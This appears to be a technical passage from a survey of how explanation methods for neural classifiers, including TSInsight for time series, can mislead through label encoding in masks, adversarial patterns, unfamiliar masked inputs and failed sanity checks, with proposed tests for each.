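*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) pairs minimal sufficient regions with minimal sets of entries whose change can alter the prediction. Every set of one kind shares at least one entry with every set of the other. In the example, each spike is a minimal sufficient region, and altering the label requires changing both. Both definitions depend only on the label, so they don't distinguish between the spikes. Removing each spike from the complete recording and measuring the probability reveals the difference.

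Research on text classifiers adds a stricter requirement called *comprehensiveness*. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) defines a selection as comprehensive if nobody could infer the right label from the words left out. Here, a comprehensive region has to contain both spikes. This requirement guards against missing a second cue, but the resulting region doesn't show what the classifier relied on either, because it includes a temperature spike that contributed nothing to this prediction.

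In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) search for either the smallest region that preserves a frozen image classifier's output or the smallest region whose deletion changes it. On photographs, deletion generally needed fewer pixels than preservation. In the two-spike example it needs more, because one spike is enough to preserve the label but both must be deleted to change it.

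They also show how to test whether the classifier relies on what a region contains. Much of what survived in the pixels that preserved the prediction "school bus" was yellow, while for minivans it was mostly edges, with little colour. They then swapped the colour channels of the complete photographs. Of 42 school buses that the classifier had labelled correctly, only 8.3% on average kept the label, compared with 83.3% of 21 minivans. The samples are small, but the test is a good one because it changes a single property of a complete image. It also confirmed that colour mattered without using the explanation that had suggested it.

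### Regions whose position gives away the class

Some methods train the network that selects the region together with the classifier that receives it. The choice of region can then encode the class. Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler (2019) describe the simplest version in *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery*. With two classes, the mask network shows nothing for one class and a few arbitrary pixels for the other. The classifier can then get every answer right, whatever those pixels contain.

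One experiment added four solid rectangles to each image of a handwritten digit from 0 to 4. A mask network and a classifier were trained together, with a loss that rewarded the right class and penalised the information left in the masked image. The masks kept rectangles and often avoided the digit's strokes altogether, yet accuracy was about 99%.

Next they cut a randomly placed window into each mask, so the classifier received more of the original image than before. Accuracy fell to about 33% for some digits, although extra pixels should do little harm to a classifier that recognises digits. Part of the fall occurred because the classifier had never received such windows. After further training on them, its worst accuracy for any digit rose to 70.3%. But the classifier was almost certainly reading a code in the masks, since they contained hardly any strokes to recognise.

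Training with random windows addressed this problem. A code that depends on exactly which pixels are visible stops working under random windows, so the mask has to keep evidence that still holds when more pixels are added. The new masks concentrated on the strokes, and accuracy with random windows stayed above 93% for every digit.

The amount of the image that a mask keeps can also reveal the class, even when the mask hides the relevant objects. In one test, the task was to predict the number of digits in photographs of house numbers. With a tight limit on information, the masks hid the digits and showed the area around them. The mask's L1 norm, a measure of sparsity, was enough on its own to predict the right count 59% of the time, only 3 percentage points less often than the classifier that received the masked image.

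For anomalies, however, region size ought to depend on the class, because a normal recording has no spike to keep. Zhmoginov and colleagues tried a second objective that discourages any link between mask and class. It worked on the digits with rectangles but failed when the task was to detect whether an image contained an added rectangle. A good mask for that task opens only when the rectangle is there, which the objective discouraged. A link between region size and class is therefore a reason to check whether a method is using a code, but doesn't prove by itself that it is.

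### How much accuracy the code can supply

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves that joint training rewards this outcome. If the input fully determines the label and has at least as many entries as there are classes, the best solution under a penalty on region size selects at most one entry. The selecting network classifies the input itself and transmits the result through the position of the entry it selects.

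Jethani et al. (2021) tested several methods on handwritten digits. To measure how much the selected pixels themselves reveal, they trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images in which each pixel was visible with a probability of one half. Because the visible pixels were chosen at random, regardless of the digit, EVAL-X could not learn to infer the digit from which pixels were shown.

| Method | Training of the classifier | Accuracy with that classifier | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
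|---|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel per image | together with the selecting network | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | together with the selecting network | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | on random selections | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is about what guessing would give. A single pixel is an unusual input for EVAL-X, which was trained on about 392 of 784 pixels at a time, but the conclusion still holds because one background pixel can't identify a digit. Jethani and colleagues introduce REAL-X as the remedy. It trains its classifier on random selections so that the classifier can't adapt to the selecting network.

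Separate training doesn't remove every code. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) say that an explanation encodes if knowing which entries it selected helps to predict the label even after we know their values. In their example, the input has three binary entries, a, b and c. The label usually equals a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. An explanation that shows only a when c is 1 and only b when c is 0 hides c, even though c determined which entry to show.

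When REAL-X could select only one entry, it left out the switch in this way on at least 80% of simulated inputs. It did so every time on composite images of cats and dogs, where a colour determined which animal picture supplied the label. A size limit can therefore cause encoding, because it leaves no room for both the switch and the evidence. This is a reason not to always seek the smallest region.

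EVAL-X did not detect the problem on those images. It scored the explanations that hid the switch at −0.41 and an explanation that always showed the same patch at −0.61, where higher is better. Puli and colleagues' own measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for the information in the selection and reversed the ranking, with scores of −0.87 and −0.61 respectively. The penalty requires another learned model, and errors in that model can make the score misleading.

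In more recent work on text classifiers, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025, *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*) trained a network to select 10% of each beer review without regard to the label, then trained a classifier on the selections. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, while an ordinary classifier trained on full reviews reached about 58% on the same fragments. The 95% partly reflects memorisation, because the new classifier did much worse on reviews it hadn't seen. Even so, such a classifier gives the selecting network misleading feedback, which can strengthen an accidental pattern. In one of their examples, the network selected a full stop as evidence that a review was positive.

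They add an attacker, a third network that selects words from the same review to make the classifier give the wrong class. The classifier then learns to treat those words as uninformative. If a full stop has become a sign of a positive review, the attacker can turn it into a sign of a negative one by selecting it in negative reviews, but negative words are much harder to find in a positive review.

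*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports an even simpler code, in which the selecting network eventually chose the first sentence for one class and any other sentence for the other class. The remedy was to compare the positions of selected sentences between classes and reject versions of the model in which they differed too much. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) goes further and selects features step by step without access to the full set, so the network can't encode the values of features it hasn't received.

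### What a frozen classifier prevents

These results concern classifiers trained jointly with a mask or selection, except for the tests with separately trained evaluators. TSInsight's classifier is frozen, so it can't learn that one background pixel means "3" and another means "7". The autoencoder therefore can't use an arbitrary code.

The autoencoder can still do the classification itself and generate a new signal that triggers the right class, as it can when γ = 0. The reconstruction term penalizes this but doesn't prevent it.

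We could test this with little computation by using Zhmoginov and colleagues' random windows. We would replace random stretches of z with the original readings and check whether the prediction holds. If the classifier labels the original recording correctly, restoring more of it should rarely produce a wrong answer. If it often does, the prediction on z probably depended on a pattern that the autoencoder had arranged. We found no such test of TSInsight.

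### Inputs unlike the training data

The frozen classifier learned from complete recordings, but the explanation method gives it recordings that are mostly zeros. Its output on these may be weak evidence of how it handles normal inputs. Siddiqui and colleagues expect this "slight mismatch" to lower accuracy. The mismatch could also raise accuracy if the sparse signal happens to trigger the right class for a reason that plays no role in complete recordings.

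The rectangle experiment shows that unfamiliar inputs affect these tests, since the classifier did much better once it had trained on the altered masks. The 58% that Liu and colleagues report is ambiguous for the same reason. They take it to mean that random fragments contain little about the reviewer's opinion, but the full-text classifier had never been trained on fragments, so it may have missed some of the evidence in them.

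One way to make masked inputs familiar is a test called ROAR, which trains a new classifier on them. Each explanation method then needs its own new classifier, and the result describes that classifier instead of the frozen one. The new classifier can also learn any code in the selections. *Don't be fooled* (2023) explains that retraining can therefore give high scores to methods that encode the label in the positions of the removed features. Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR gives its best possible score to the explanation that hides the switch.

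EVAL-X avoids learning the code and needs only one evaluator for all methods. But if the evaluator learns from the dataset's labels, it measures what a region reveals about the data. To study a particular classifier, it would have to learn from that classifier's predictions. Even then, it would estimate how well the region predicts the frozen classifier's answers on complete inputs, but it would not show how the classifier reached those answers.

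Formby and colleagues reduce the mismatch by training the classifier on masked images too. They call the resulting explanations causal because the classifier's prediction on a masked image comes only from what the mask lets through. But the removed pixels still influenced which pixels the mask network kept. A training term keeps the classifier's internal response to the masked image close to its response to the complete one. This makes it harder for the two networks to learn an arbitrary code, but they still could because they are trained jointly.

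Filling the gaps with plausible content leaves the classifier unchanged. Wagner and colleagues decided against using a generative model to do this because of the extra computation. Such a model can also put the removed evidence back.

Oublal and colleagues argue that masked time series are still unfamiliar to the classifier, even in recent methods designed to avoid this problem. Their own method, TimeSAE, removes most of the mismatch by decoding a full series, but because that series has no gaps, it doesn't show which entries the classifier could do without.

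### When zero is itself a reading

Wagner and colleagues use zero as the baseline value because, after standardisation, it is a uniform grey that carries comparatively little information. They report that their classifiers were less certain about this grey image than about a blurred photograph. For a time series, however, zero is usually a channel's average reading, which can itself be evidence.

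The smallest sufficient region can omit a feature the classifier used, as Puli and colleagues' switch example shows. Suppose a frozen classifier uses c as a switch, returning a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. If removed features are filled with zeros, the smallest sufficient region for the input a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 contains a and c. For the input a = 0, b = 1, c = 0, it contains only b. The switch matters equally for both inputs, but the second region omits it because the zero fill leaves c at its correct value.

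The results on the synthetic machine data probably have a similar cause. All twelve methods that Mercier and colleagues compared reached 90% agreement there with only 1% of the entries, or one or two readings out of 150. Most of the recordings were probably normal and already had the right label before the test restored any entries. The methods differed only above 90% agreement. To reach 95% agreement, the best method needed 2% of the entries and LIME needed 90%.

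Zhmoginov and colleagues give the classifier a second channel, which is 1 for visible pixels and 0 for hidden ones, so that it can tell a black pixel from a hidden one. Jethani and colleagues mark hidden pixels with a value that never occurs in the data. Both methods require a classifier trained to handle them, so neither works with an ordinary frozen classifier. The second channel also has a drawback in joint training. It gives the classifier the shape of the mask directly, which makes a code easier to learn.

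### Adversarial patterns

An *adversarial* input is designed to mislead a classifier, usually by following the classifier's gradient towards a chosen class. Methods that learn a region by training through a frozen classifier follow the same gradient, so they can accidentally produce patterns that mislead the classifier.

Wagner and colleagues measured how easily this happens. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they searched for a mask that would make the classifier predict the class it had considered least likely. The search started from an empty image and had no sparsity penalty. It succeeded for 100% of the photographs on all four classifiers. In one case, the classifier labeled a masked photograph of an agama lizard "limousine" with a probability of 1.

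The masks could only move each colour value of each pixel between grey and its original value. A mask can't create a spike in a stretch of zeros, but partial dimming creates edges and textures that the photograph didn't contain, and these were enough to act as false evidence. Using a mask instead of a reconstructed signal therefore gives only limited protection.

The remedy is a *gradient filter*. It is based on the assumption that a neuron's activation (the size of its response) indicates that a feature, such as an edge, is present at some position.

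1. Run the original image through the classifier and record every neuron's activation after each nonlinear layer except the final classification layer.
2. Run the masked image through the classifier.
3. When computing the gradient of the classification term, block the part that passes through any neuron whose activation now lies outside the range from zero to its original value.

If a neuron had an activation of 3 on the original image, the mask receives gradient through it only while its activation on the masked image is between 0 and 3. If the original activation was 0, any positive activation blocks the gradient. The search can therefore use features that were at the same position in the original, but the gradient doesn't push it to add new ones. This gradient filter has no settings and doesn't change the classifier's predictions.

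With the filter, the same search reached the unlikely class for 0.2% of the photographs on one classifier and for none on the other three. The explanation for the correct class, agama, was much sparser without the filter. Wagner and colleagues suspect that the unfiltered search added artificial structures so that it could keep fewer pixels. Sparsity is therefore a poor measure of quality unless something else rules out adversarial evidence, which can also make a region very sparse.

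Wagner and colleagues also applied the filtered method to a classifier for diabetic eye disease and compared the explanations with lesions that four experts had marked in 89 images. A lesion counted as found if the explanation covered at least half of it. By this measure, the method found small red dots in 86% of the images that had them, compared with 50% for an earlier method based on coarse heat maps. This makes it plausible that the classifier used the lesions, but the comparison doesn't test that directly.

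The filter can also block real evidence. Removing one part of an image may raise a neuron's activation because that part had been inhibiting the neuron. The increase reflects how the classifier works, but the filter treats it as false evidence.

The same filter could be applied to the gradient of TSInsight's classification term. It would discourage invented spikes and also displaced ones, because a spike in a new position activates neurons that were inactive there on the original recording. It might therefore partly replace the reconstruction term, without favouring large irrelevant readings. Nobody appears to have tried this. The random-noise term of Suhail and colleagues (2025) gives their image masks some protection, since a fragile pattern is less likely to work with many different fills.

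### Tiny regions that the classifier really accepts

Sometimes a region looks meaningless because meaningless pixels are enough for the classifier. In *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) found that classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, made confident predictions with 95% of an image masked. The remaining pixels showed nothing people could recognise. For ImageNet, pixels near the border were sufficient.

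The remaining pixels kept their original values, unlike pixels altered in an adversarial attack. Carter and colleagues also found that such pixels were enough to train new classifiers to high accuracy on test images, and concluded that the patterns are real regularities of the datasets. The objection to ROAR applies here too, because a new classifier could learn from the positions of the selected pixels as well as their values if the positions differ between classes.

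If the regularities are real, the explanation is correct and the fault is in the classifier or its training data. Smoothing the mask until it covers a recognisable object would then hide that fault. Carter and colleagues found that it helped to change the classifier, either by combining several networks or by randomly dropping parts of the input during training.

A tiny region may be enough for the classifier to make its prediction, but that doesn't prove the classifier relies on that region when given the whole image. For example, it may predict "dog" from the border of a dog photograph when nothing else is visible, yet use the dog itself when it can. We could test this by putting the border of a cat photograph around the complete dog and checking whether the prediction changes.

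A second substitution helps to separate real evidence from a code. It keeps the region's positions but fills them with values from an input of another class. If the prediction stays the same, it depends on the positions rather than the values. The test would be worth trying on the regions of about five pixels that Bassan and colleagues (2025) found for handwritten digits. Because of the joint training, the small size of these regions could reflect either a real regularity or a partial code.

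### Replacing the classifier with a random one

An explanation of a classifier should change when the classifier does. Jethani and colleagues report that when Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2018 by giving networks random weights, the explanations still looked acceptable. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) adapts the test to time series. It randomises the classifier's layers one by one, starting at the output, and measures how similar each new attribution is to the original. Accuracy should fall towards chance, and the attribution should change as it does.

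Mercier and colleagues included tests with random weights and shuffled training labels in their comparison of time-series methods, but they didn't compare TSInsight. Siddiqui and colleagues call their suppression test a "sanity check", but it tests the ranking only on the trained classifier. I found no results from a randomised-classifier check of TSInsight.

The method needs one because the reconstruction term makes the output resemble the recording whatever the classifier computes. Take the four-entry input (3, 2, 1, 0.1) again, with a classifier that uses only the second and third entries through the score 2x₂ + x₃. Now replace it with a classifier that uses only the fourth, through the score 2x₄. If z can take any values, the best outputs are:

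| Weights | Original classifier, uses entries 2 and 3 | Replacement, uses entry 4 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, β = 0.001 | (3.00, 2.01, 1.00, 0.10) | (3.00, 2.00, 1.00, 0.41) |
| γ = 0.05, β = 0.2 | (1.00, 1.32, 0, 0) | (1.00, 0, 0, 0.91) |

The first row uses the published weights for the synthetic data. The two classifiers use no entries in common, but both outputs rank the entries in the same order as the input, so the attribution would fail the check. With the weights in the second row, the entries each classifier uses affect the result. The first entry survives at 1.00 in both cases, so its presence is not evidence about either classifier.

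For a trained autoencoder, the check would take four steps:

1. Make a copy of the classifier with random weights, and a second copy trained on shuffled labels. The second is useful because a network with random weights may have unusually weak gradients.
2. Tune a fresh copy of the plain autoencoder through each of them, with the same γ, β and number of updates as for the real classifier.
3. Tune one more copy with the classification term removed.
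4. Subtract the plain autoencoder's output from each result, and compare the changes that tuning made.

The subtraction matters because all the outputs will resemble the recording, and will therefore resemble one another. If tuning through the real classifier makes about the same changes as tuning without a classifier, the surviving region reflects the size of the readings and the autoencoder's capacity.

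The random classifier can also test for encoding. Before tuning, its accuracy should be close to guessing. If the autoencoder is tuned with the true labels as the target and the classifier becomes accurate on decoded outputs for new recordings, the improvement must come from the autoencoder, since only it learned. This would show that the autoencoder can solve the task and signal the answer through a frozen network, but not that it does so when the classifier is good.

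Passing the check doesn't establish that an attribution is faithful, and a faithful attribution can fail it. According to *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Yona and Greenfeld showed in 2021 that the result depends on the data. In the synthetic machine recordings, the spike is both the largest reading and the evidence for the label, so a faithful attribution would look the same as a copy of the largest readings. A more informative dataset would also contain large spikes in a channel where they are unrelated to the label. If the trained classifier ignores those spikes, a faithful output should leave them out.
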